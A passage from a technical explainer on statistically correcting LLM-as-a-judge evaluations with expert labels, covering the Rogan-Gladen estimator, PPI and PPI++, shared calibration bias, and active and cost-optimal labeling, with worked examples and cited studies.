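This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who popularized it in 1978. The judge flagged 26% of the pool, so the estimate is (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16/0.65, or 24.6%.

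The correction matters most when true cases are rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2022) describes a blood test that detects everyone with antibodies and wrongly flags 1% of people without them. If 1% of the population has antibodies, nearly 2% will test positive. Researchers usually measured the sensitivity of such tests on patients with a confirmed infection and the specificity on blood drawn before the pandemic. Neither group was a random sample of the population being studied, and the correction doesn't require them to be.

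### The confidence interval

All three inputs to the formula are estimates, and each adds to the variance:

variance = [F(1 − F)/N + E² × S(1 − S)/40 + (1 − E)² × C(1 − C)/160] / (S + C − 1)²

F is the flag rate, E the estimated error rate, S the sensitivity and C the specificity. The terms in the square bracket are 0.00002 for the flag rate, 0.00028 for the sensitivity and 0.00032 for the specificity. Dividing their sum by 0.65² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The margin is therefore 7.5 points, and the interval runs from 17.1% to 32.1%. The 200 expert labels alone had a margin of 5.5 points. About 110 expert labels without a judge would give the same precision as this estimate, which uses all 200.

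The simple formula can fail in small samples. For example, if the judge caught all 40 wrong outputs, the formula would treat the judge's sensitivity as 100% with no uncertainty. In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published an interval that avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the pool. Their method also shifts the interval's center slightly. In the running example, their interval is 17.3% to 32.8%.

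*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimator and interval for AI judges. The paper's simulations used a judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 200 labeled outputs, and 1,000 outputs graded by the judge alone. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracies, the corrected intervals had coverage close to 95%. Intervals from the raw judge scores almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error nearly canceled. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates had coverage of 95% to 99%.

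### Why a small denominator is dangerous

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the share of wrong outputs the judge flags minus the share of acceptable outputs it flags, which here is 75% − 10% = 65 percentage points, or 0.65. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags at random has a J of 0.

When the model's error rate rises by one point, this judge's flag rate rises by only 0.65 points. The estimator has to reverse that shrinkage by dividing by 0.65, which also enlarges every random error in the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity. For the poor judge from the earlier sections, the result is almost useless:

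| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 90% | 0.65 | 24.6% ± 7.5 | 21.7% ± 4.4 |
| Poor | 40% | 81% | 0.21 | 34.1% ± 31.0 | 20.6% ± 5.4 |

The reason is easier to see after rearranging the formula. When sensitivity and specificity come from the same expert sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals

experts' average + (1/J) × (judge's average in the pool − judge's average in the expert sample)

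= 20% + 1.54 × (26% − 23%) = 24.6%

This is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J. The best weight for this judge was 0.58, and any weight above 1.15 made the estimate worse than the expert labels alone. For right-or-wrong grades, the best weight is never above 1, because it can't exceed the difference between the experts' error rates for flagged and accepted outputs. The Rogan-Gladen weight is never below 1. Plain PPI's weight of exactly 1 therefore always lies between the best weight and the Rogan-Gladen weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

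Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen approach is more precise than the expert labels alone, as does *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). With a very large pool, Lee and colleagues' condition is equivalent to requiring a squared correlation above one half between judge and experts. The running example falls short, at 0.38. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of the outputs are wrong, 89% when a fifth are wrong, and 96% when one in twenty is. PPI++ has no such threshold when there are enough labels to set its weight.

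Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. So the method can work, but it needs a much better judge than PPI++ does.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 outputs and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, 70% or 80%. At 60%, where J is 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With about 20 expert labels, the estimates were also noticeably biased. In their test on votes for Claude Opus 4, J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, about three times as wide as those from PPI++.

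### The same model, fitted by likelihood

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is imprecise because of how it uses the data. In 1970, the statistician Aaron Tenenbein published a maximum-likelihood method that uses the same two error rates and is much more precise. It finds the error rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed grades most probable.

In the running example, the likelihood method gives an error rate of 21.7%, the same as double sampling. The judge flagged a larger share of the pool than of the expert sample. Rogan-Gladen treats the sample's sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 90% as fixed, so it attributes all the extra flags to more wrong outputs. The likelihood method also allows for sampling error in those two rates. It raises the sensitivity to 78% and lowers the specificity to 88%, so fewer extra wrong outputs are needed to account for the flags. Chen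 and colleagues show that in large samples this method is exactly as precise as PPI++.

### When the error rate changes

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does have one real advantage. Suppose that a month after the experts graded the 200 outputs, users start asking about a topic that the model knows less well, and the judge now flags 40% of outputs. The developer has no new expert labels. If the judge still catches 75% of wrong outputs and accepts 90% of acceptable ones, the true error rate must be about 46%. The methods give these estimates from the old labels:

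| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | (40% − 10%) / 0.65 | 46% |
| Plain PPI | 40% − 3% | 37% |
| PPI++ | 20% + 0.58 × (40% − 23%) | 30% |

Plain PPI fails because the judge's bias depends on the error rate, even if the judge hasn't changed. When 20% of outputs are wrong, false alarms add 8 points to the judge's estimate and missed errors subtract 5, so it overstates the error rate by 3 points. When 46% are wrong, false alarms add about 5 points and missed errors subtract almost 12, so it understates the error rate by 6 points. False alarms and missed errors cancel when about 29% of outputs are wrong. PPI++ does even worse because it treats a higher flag rate as partly due to chance, which is sensible for two random samples from the same population but wrong after a real change.

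Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They fixed the true accuracy of the new outputs at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labeled outputs between 25% and 75%. Rogan-Gladen was the only one of the five estimators they compared that remained unbiased. They argue that this situation is common, because developers often pay for one set of expert labels and then apply it to batches of outputs that arrive later. PPI would need fresh labels from each batch. Rogan-Gladen does not, but its estimates are less precise. In the example, its estimate of 46% has a margin of about 10 points.

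Because the estimator needs only the two error rates, the developer can choose how many wrong and acceptable outputs to label, as medical researchers do with patients and healthy volunteers. In the original example, the best mix would be about 64 wrong and 136 acceptable outputs, but this reduces the margin only from 7.5 points to 7.2. The developer also can't find the extra wrong outputs by searching among those the judge flagged, because the labeled set would then contain too few of the errors the judge misses, and the judge's sensitivity would look too high.

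This depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same. A medical test reacts to something fairly specific in the blood, though even its accuracy can vary between groups of patients. An AI judge reads whole answers, and it may catch crude mistakes but miss subtle ones. If the error rate rises because the questions have become harder, the judge may also become less accurate.

### One calibration for several models

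*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that measuring a judge's error rates once and assuming they hold for every new model can produce confident but wrong comparisons.

Fiedler derives the bias that results from applying one model's calibration to another. For an error rate, it is

[error rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − error rate) × change in specificity] / J

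Suppose the developer calibrates the judge on model A, as in the running example, and uses it on model B, which also has an error rate of 20%. If B's mistakes are subtler and the judge catches 65% of them instead of 75%, B's estimated error rate will be 3.1 percentage points too low. If instead B's style leads the judge to accept 85% of B's acceptable outputs rather than 90%, the estimate will be 6.2 points too high. Changes in specificity matter more when errors are rare, because most outputs are then acceptable.

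PPI can't avoid the problem by sharing labels in the same way. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses labels for one model's outputs to estimate another model's accuracy, the only weight that gives an unbiased estimate is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The advantage of PPI++ comes from having labels for each model.

In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. When J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, shared calibration gave a more biased comparison than the raw judge scores, with lower coverage. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

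The study then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The answer key supplied the expert labels, which were available for a random third of the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The shared calibration used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a new one. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models.

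| Subject | Judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw judge scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
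| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

(The differences are in percentage points, and a plus sign means that Gemma 3 was more accurate.)

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared calibration with Mistral Large as judge put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its raw scores already put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When both models share one calibration, the specificity cancels in the subtraction and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. This widens the gap and never changes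 which model is ahead. Here, −12.7 divided by Qwen's J of 0.38 is about −33.

Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately for each model, using twice as many labels, removed the false confidence but gave an interval for the difference of −64 to +53 points. PPI++ favored the right model, but its interval of +6 to +24 narrowly excluded the true difference. All the biology estimates come from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may explain part of the miss.

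Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in math, where the difference was compatible with zero for both judges. Shared calibration still produced a significant advantage for Qwen in math, although the models were almost equal. The check also needs a lot of data. With 200 labels for each of two models and a judge like the one in the running example, the difference in J would have a margin of error of about 20 points, while a difference of only 5 or 10 points can distort a close comparison. Shared calibration is attractive because it requires fewer labels, and collecting labels for every new model removes much of that advantage.

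Neither judge is among the strongest models now available. A better judge would have a higher J and so magnify mistakes less, but a high J on one model's answers doesn't show that the judge treats another model's answers the same way.

### Error rates borrowed from other data

Some researchers take at least one error rate from data where they know the truth. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many scientific preprints language models have written. It takes the detectors' false-alarm rate from papers of 2020–2022, before language models were in wide use, much as COVID researchers used blood samples from before the pandemic. No similar source exists for the sensitivity, so the paper assumes that the detectors miss almost nothing. If a detector flags 20% of papers and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, that assumption gives an estimate of about 16%. If the detector catches only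 80% of machine-written papers, the correct estimate is 20%.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. In a labeled set, their judge correctly identified 61 of 70 matching pairs of criticisms and 91 of 94 pairs that didn't match. They applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs written by two humans, without testing whether the judge was equally accurate on those. They report an overlap of 21% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human ones. The human estimate is more fragile because it is about as small as the judge's false-alarm rate, which was 3 in 94, or about 3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

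When the flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate, subtracting the false-alarm rate leaves almost nothing. In a survey of North Carolina residents without COVID symptoms, the share of positive tests was below the estimated false-alarm rate, so the formula gave a negative estimate of the share with antibodies. Rosin and colleagues follow the usual practice of reporting such an estimate as zero.

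The extreme case is a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects. When the flag rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero if the specificity is 100% and negative if it is lower, so no correction can recover the missing defects. If the developer knew from other data that the gate caught 20% of bad conversations, zero flags in 100 would suggest an error rate below about 18%. But the gate caught none of the 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, and zero flags therefore set no upper limit on the error rate. PPI would rely on the human grades alone.

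In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind this gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The notes had no effect on the gate, which was triggered only by technical failures and a few fixed rules. Using the notes as the judge's verdict would have given the developer something to correct.

### Pass-or-fail decisions

Feng and colleagues use the judge's sensitivity and specificity to decide whether a model's error rate is below a safety limit. They convert the limit into a flag rate, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to certify that fewer than 30% of outputs are wrong, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that doesn't meet the limit. If 30% of outputs were wrong, the judge would be expected to flag 10% + 0.65 × 30% = 29.5% of them all. Subtracting 4.4 points for uncertainty leaves 25.1%, and the model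 is certified if the judge flags less than that share of the pool. The judge flagged 26%, so the model is not certified.

The experts' 200 labels alone would have certified the model, as would PPI++. For a limit of 30%, a test on 200 labels requires an observed error rate below 24.7%, and the experts found 20%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, PPI was also usually better than their method at recognizing models that met the standard. They accept this disadvantage because their method shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing a judge. But a developer can use the same expert labels to compute a PPI estimate and to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

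### What prior knowledge of the judge is worth

Almost all the uncertainty in the Rogan-Gladen estimate comes from measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a small sample. If the developer knew that these were exactly 75% and 90%, the margin in the running example would fall from 7.5 points to 1.3, far better than PPI++ can do. But those values would have to be very accurate. Assuming a specificity of 92% when it is really 90% would shift the estimate by 2.3 points, more than the 1.3-point margin.

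Feng and colleagues suggest restricting both error rates to a plausible range, a compromise between knowing them exactly and knowing nothing about them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues build such limits into the likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). They use the expert labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate, which is a range that has a 75% probability of containing the rate. They then look for the best-fitting values inside those ranges.

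In the running example, the limits would change nothing, because the likelihood method's 78% and 88% are already inside them. They matter when the flag rate in the pool would otherwise push the judge's estimated error rates far from what the experts observed. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Separate limits for groups of outputs, based on the judge's confidence, reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

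The gain comes with some bias. Shen and colleagues show that if a developer fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate can still be more accurate than the unrestricted method's when data are scarce, because variance falls by more than enough to offset the bias. As the data grow, the variance shrinks but the bias remains, so the unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate. Their theory covers fixed values but not ranges calculated from the same labels. A lower average error also doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval, because the usual interval assumes that the bias is negligible.

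## Which outputs should the experts label?

Of the 200 expert labels in the running example, 174 confirmed the judge's grade. If the developer can tell in advance where the judge is likely to be wrong, the experts can label more of those outputs, and the same number of labels will give a more precise estimate of the judge's bias. The labeled outputs are then no longer typical, so the estimate has to correct for how the developer chose them. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives a general method for choosing the outputs and correcting the estimate, called active inference.

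### Unequal chances of a label

The developer gives every output a labeling probability, π, which is higher where the judge seems more likely to be wrong. A random draw with that probability then decides whether the output goes to the experts. The estimate is the weighted one already used for missing grades, with the judge's grade, J, as the prediction:

estimate = average over all outputs of [J + (R/π) × (Y − J)]

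Y is the expert's grade, and R is 1 if the experts labeled the output and 0 if they didn't. Because R/π is 1 on average, J cancels and each output contributes Y on average. This holds for any probabilities above zero that the developer sets without knowing the expert's grade. So a bad guess about where the judge makes mistakes makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When every output has the same probability, the method is plain PPI.

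### The best probabilities

The variance formula is the one for equal probabilities, except that π can now differ between outputs:

variance = {Var(Y) + average of [(1/π − 1) × s²]} / number of outputs

Here s² is the expected squared difference between judge and expert for an output of that kind, and s is the root-mean-square error. The choice of probabilities affects only the average of s²/π.

A small increase in an output's labeling probability π lowers its s²/π at a rate of s²/π². If this rate is higher for output A than for output B, the developer can lower the variance by moving a little probability from B to A, without changing the expected number of expert labels. No such move can lower the variance further once s²/π² is the same for every output, which happens when π is proportional to s.

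For right-or-wrong grades, s² is the probability that the judge and the expert disagree, so an output's labeling probability should be proportional to the square root of that probability. If the judge is four times as likely to be wrong about one output as about another, the experts should be twice as likely to label the first. Neyman's rule for dividing a sample among fixed strata rests on the same logic, but active inference can give each output its own labeling probability.

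The average of s²/π equals the square of the average s divided by the share of outputs labeled if the probabilities are the best ones, and the average of s² divided by the same share if they are equal. These two values are the same when s is the same for every output, so the best probabilities improve on equal ones only when the judge is more reliable on some outputs than on others.

### An example with 200 labels

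Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 outputs and the developer can afford 200 expert labels. The judge marks about 80% of its verdicts as high-confidence. It disagrees with the experts on 4% of those and 49% of the rest, so overall disagreement is 13%, as before.

| Judge's report | Outputs | Disagreement | s | Labeling probability | Expected labels | Labels under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
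| Sure | 8,000 | 4% | 0.2 | 1.33% | 107 | 160 |
| Unsure | 2,000 | 49% | 0.7 | 4.67% | 93 | 40 |

The average of s²/π falls from 6.5 under uniform sampling to 4.5, which cuts the variance of the correction by 31% and the margin of error from 5.0 points to 4.2. With uniform sampling, the developer would need about 290 labels to get the same margin.

More than half of the labels still go to outputs where the judge's confidence is high, although it is right on 96% of them. These outputs make up most of the pool, so even a small error rate among them matters for the total.

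Because each output is selected independently at random, the number of labels will usually be between 170 and 230. A developer with a strict budget could instead draw exactly 107 sure outputs and 93 unsure ones.

### All at once or one at a time

The example uses what Zrnic and Candès call the batch version. The developer runs the judge on everything, estimates s for each output, scales the probabilities to fit the budget, and makes all the random draws at once. This suits a developer who already has a good judge.

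In the sequential version, the developer goes through the outputs one by one, using the labels collected so far to retrain the predictor and revise the labeling probabilities. Each output's contribution to the estimate is still unbiased, because its prediction and labeling probability depend only on earlier labels. But the contributions are no longer independent, so the confidence interval needs a version of the central limit theorem that allows this dependence. That version requires the predictor and the labeling rule to eventually stabilize.

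The sequential version also needs a way to spread the labeling budget over the whole pool. Zrnic and Candès limit the labeling probability when labels have been used faster than planned. They also periodically use the leftover budget regardless of the predictor's confidence, since an overconfident predictor would otherwise leave much of it unused.

### When the judge's confidence is misleading

The judge's confidence might be unrelated to its accuracy. If the judge and experts actually disagree on 13% of outputs in both groups, the plan with 107 and 93 labels gives a variance for the correction that is 29% higher than with uniform sampling. The margin is then 5.7 points, slightly worse than the 5.5 points from 200 random expert labels with no judge.

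Very small labeling probabilities are a greater danger. If the judge's reported uncertainty about an output is near zero, that output might have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being labeled. If the judge is wrong about it and the experts do label it, the error counts 2,000 times and moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. Usually the experts label none of these outputs, and the estimate misses any errors among them.

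Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing the active plan with uniform sampling. An even mix of the two gives these changes in the variance of the correction:

| Plan | Sure outputs labeled | Unsure outputs labeled | If the confidence is accurate | If it is meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 160 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix | 133 | 67 | −25% | +8% |
| Fully active | 107 | 93 | −31% | +29% |

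The even mix keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the loss. It also keeps every probability at 1% or higher, so no single error can move the estimate by more than one point.

Mixing also helps with the less obvious mistake of labeling outputs in proportion to the judge's error rate instead of its square root. In the example, this would select 49 sure outputs and 151 unsure ones, and the correction would have exactly the same variance as with uniform sampling. The same is true for any judge, because s²/π is then equal for all outputs. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès themselves use an uncertainty score proportional to the predicted error rate. In the example, an even mix of that plan and uniform sampling gives 105 sure and 95 unsure outputs, which is almost the ideal division.

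Later work looks for better protection against poor uncertainty scores, which can make the estimates very noisy and the intervals wide (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025). In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn how to turn the scores into labeling probabilities, choosing the rule that gives the lowest variance from a family of smooth rules.

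### Savings on real data

Zrnic and Candès tested the batch version on three datasets with known labels, hiding the labels and revealing only those that each method selected. They compared active inference with plain PPI, which used the same predictions, and with estimates from the labels alone.

One dataset was a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election. The goal was to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's political messaging, and a model trained on half the data predicted each person's answer from age, education, party and similar facts. Active inference needed about 25% fewer answers than PPI for the same interval width. It needed over 85% fewer for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump than an estimate from the answers alone. Most of this reduction came from the predictions, since these figures imply that PPI would have needed roughly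 80% and 60% fewer.

The saving over PPI was 20% to 25% on protein data, with predictions from the structure model AlphaFold, and over 60% on census data, where the target was the relationship between age and income. Part of the larger saving would exist even if the predictor were equally reliable for everyone, because some people's incomes affect the slope of a regression much more than others'. The best labeling probability is the expected error multiplied by this influence.

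All of these savings depended on a well-trained predictor. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only 10 answers, active inference did worse than PPI with the same model. The sequential version, which retrained the model after every 100 new answers, needed 30% to 35% fewer answers than PPI. But PPI used the original model throughout, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better choices of whom to ask or from better predictions.

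Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the published code on the same survey and varied only the share of uniform sampling in the mix. Fully uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default even mix. They found a similar pattern on two other real datasets (politeness ratings and wine reviews) and one synthetic dataset. In these sequential experiments, the benefit seems to have come from retraining the predictor rather than from choosing what to label.

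They also analyzed a rule that sets each labeling probability from past data alone, and showed that it soon settles on a constant probability equal to the budget. Uniform sampling is the natural result because a rule that ignores the current output can't favor difficult ones, so the analysis doesn't prove that confidence scores are useless. The experiments are better evidence, and suggest that a predictor still learning from few labels is bad at predicting its own mistakes. Selection did show a gain in the batch experiment on the same survey, where the predictor had learned from half of the data.

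### Asking a language model how sure it is

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues applied active inference to labels from a language model in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024). They prompted GPT-4o to label each text, then prompted it again for the probability that its label was correct. They trained a small model on the human labels collected so far to predict the size of GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence, and used these predictions to set the probability that a human would label each text. They also tuned the weight on GPT-4o's labels, as in PPI++.

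Experiments with the method used 5,480 online requests classified as polite or not, 2,300 headlines about global warming, and 2,000 news articles classified by political leaning. The table gives the gain in effective sample size with 500 human labels.

| Target | Active, tuned weight | Uniform, full weight |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | +319% | −8% |
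| Link between affirming words and agreement on global warming | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

The comparison favors active inference, because the uniform method had no tuned weight. The uniform method's losses on the politeness targets are what one would expect from plain PPI with a mediocre judge, and tuning alone would have prevented them. The politeness targets are also regression coefficients, for which active inference is more likely to select texts with more influence on the result. That probably explains much of the 319%. The shares of left- and right-leaning articles are most like the error rate in the running example, and for those shares active inference was only slightly ahead, even with tuning.

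A further test by Gligorić and colleagues roughly separates the two effects. They added increasing amounts of random noise to GPT-4o's confidence scores for the headlines about global warming. The gain from 500 labels was 43% with the original scores and 41% with the noisiest ones, which barely distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones. The uniform method had a loss of about 3%. So nearly all of the advantage must have come from something other than the confidence scores, and Gligorić and colleagues credit the tuned weight.

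The noise did little harm in this test because the method checked the confidence scores against human labels before relying on them, which is a good way to handle unreliable confidence. If a score is unrelated to the judge's errors, the small model should learn to predict about the same error for every text, and the labeling probabilities become nearly uniform.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these precautions. Experts label outputs chosen uniformly at random until there are at least 30 labels. After that, every output keeps at least a fixed minimum probability of being chosen. The method uses the labels to learn how to predict the human grade from three AI judges' assessments, and how uncertain that prediction is. On Chatbot Arena votes, it needed about 870 human labels for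 an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Some of that difference may come from how it computes intervals, which remain valid no matter when the developer decides to stop labeling.

### When judge calls cost money too

The methods described so far take the number of labels and the size of the pool as given. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) assign prices to expert labels and model judgments and ask how to get the most precise estimate on a fixed budget.

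If every output has the same labeling probability, the answer resembles the survey statisticians' rule for double sampling. Let D be the average squared difference between judge and expert, and let c_J and c_E be the prices of a judge call and an expert label. With full weight on the judge's grades, the best share of outputs to label is

√[(c_J/c_E) × D/(Var(Y) − D)]

If D is almost as large as Var(Y) or larger, the judge isn't worth using and the experts should label everything. With active selection, the best probability for each output is

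π = s × √[(c_J/c_E)/(Var(Y) − D)]

as long as this is below 1 for every output. Otherwise, the experts label all outputs above some level of uncertainty, and the formula for the rest changes slightly. Earlier work on active inference had no such cap.

In the running example, Var(Y) is 0.16 and D is 0.13. At $20 for an expert label and two cents for a judge call, the experts should label one output in 15 under uniform sampling. With active selection, they should label one in 27 of the sure outputs and one in 8 of the unsure ones. When judge calls cost $2, they should label every unsure output and 31% of the sure ones. The table gives the cost of the precision that 320 expert labels would provide without a judge:

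| Design | Judge call at $0.02 | Judge call at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Uniform sampling, full weight | $5,360 | $6,900 |
| Uniform sampling, best weight | $4,170 | $6,180 |
| Active selection, full weight | $3,730 | $5,070 |

An expensive judge can therefore still be worthwhile if its confidence also helps identify which outputs the experts should label. But if that confidence were meaningless, the active plan for two-cent calls would cost almost $6,900, more than using the experts alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the extra variance from a bad plan depends on how much it raises the average of 1/π, where π is an output's probability of being labeled, so setting π too low adds the most variance.

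Their best-known result is for Chatbot Arena, where they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of 5 points, active selection needed about 40% of the budget required with the expensive rater alone. Both raters were models, with no humans involved in the grading. The expensive one was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compared each pair of answers ten times, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The labeling rule had also been set beforehand, using comparisons between other models.

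Human labels served as the truth in three other tests, on question answering with sources, summaries and image classification. In these tests, the experts labeled all of the first 200 items so that the method could estimate its settings. Both the active rule and the best uniform rate beat the labels alone, but on most datasets the active rule did about as well as the uniform rate or only slightly better. The active rule had a clear advantage on a version of the Chatbot Arena data from which the researchers had removed the middle half of the comparisons, leaving only those that were very easy or very hard for the cheap rater.

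Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran the active rule with perfect knowledge of the model judge's errors. On several datasets, this did far better than the version that relied on the judge's stated probabilities. The judge's errors were thus concentrated enough for active selection to help, but its probabilities didn't identify them well enough. The summaries were an exception, because the judge was so poor that even perfect knowledge of its errors helped little.

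### Choosing benchmark questions

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use the same mathematics to estimate a new model's accuracy on a large benchmark without asking it every question. This mainly reduces the cost of running the model, but it also reduces the cost of expert labels when a doctor or lawyer has to grade each answer.

This method uses predictions based on earlier models' results instead of an AI judge. Those results show what abilities each question seems to require. If the new model has a predicted chance p of answering a question correctly, the best sampling probability is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], again the root-mean-square error of the prediction. The method mixes this rule with one that favors questions likely to reveal the new model's abilities quickly, and with a little uniform sampling. It can pick any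 question in the benchmark at each step, while sequential active inference must decide on each output as it comes up and can't return to one it skipped. On two benchmark collections, the method matched the interval width of uniform sampling with as few as one-fifth as many questions.

### How active learning differs

Active inference takes its name from active learning, in which a developer chooses which outputs to label so as to improve a model the most. The two methods often select the same outputs, since a model tends to learn most from cases it is unsure about. But in active learning, the developer can label just the 200 most uncertain outputs, because the only goal is a better model.

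Those 200 labels would not give a valid error rate. In the example, they would all come from the 2,000 unsure outputs, so the experts would see none of the judge's mistakes among the other 8,000. If the judge was too strict in all of those mistakes, the estimate would be 3.2 points too high. Weighting can't fix this, because no weight can make up for outputs that had no chance of being labeled. Labeling more of the unsure outputs wouldn't help either.

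Which outputs are best to label also depends on what is being estimated. For an error rate, only the size of the judge's expected error on each output matters. For a regression coefficient, each output's influence on the coefficient matters too, so a plan that is ideal for one coefficient may be poor for another. A developer who expects to use the same labels for several purposes therefore has a reason to stay closer to uniform sampling. Either way, the developer should record each output's labeling probability, because every later estimate depends on it.

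## How many expert labels have these methods saved?

In the running example, 200 expert labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as about 320 expert labels would alone, so the developer can reach a given margin of error with 38% fewer expert labels. Most tests on real data have found smaller savings. In tests that compared two models, an off-the-shelf language model used as the judge typically replaced 6% to 12% of the human labels. In a recent test that estimated a single rate, such a judge replaced about a third.

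### Four ways to report the same gain

Some papers report narrower intervals, and others report a lower standard error, a larger effective sample size or fewer labels. These figures are easy to convert because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels. If a judge cuts the standard error by 21%, 79% of it remains. Matching the original precision then takes 0.79², or 62%, of the labels, which is a saving of 38%.

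| Label saving | 100 labels are worth | Standard error and interval width fall by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 5% |
| 20% | 125 | 11% |
| 38% | 161 | 21% |
| 50% | 200 | 29% |
| 75% | 400 | 50% |

With the best weight, the fraction of labels saved equals the squared correlation only if the pool of judged outputs is very large. Merad and colleagues tested their software on a simulated judge whose correlation with the true labels was 0.9. Combining 500 labels with 1,000 judged outputs gave an estimate about as precise as 1,100 labels would give alone. By the formula, an unlimited pool would raise that number to about 2,600.

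The savings in this section are all relative to using the human labels alone. Some of the gains from active inference were relative to plain PPI, so they can't be compared directly with these savings.

### Win rates between chatbots

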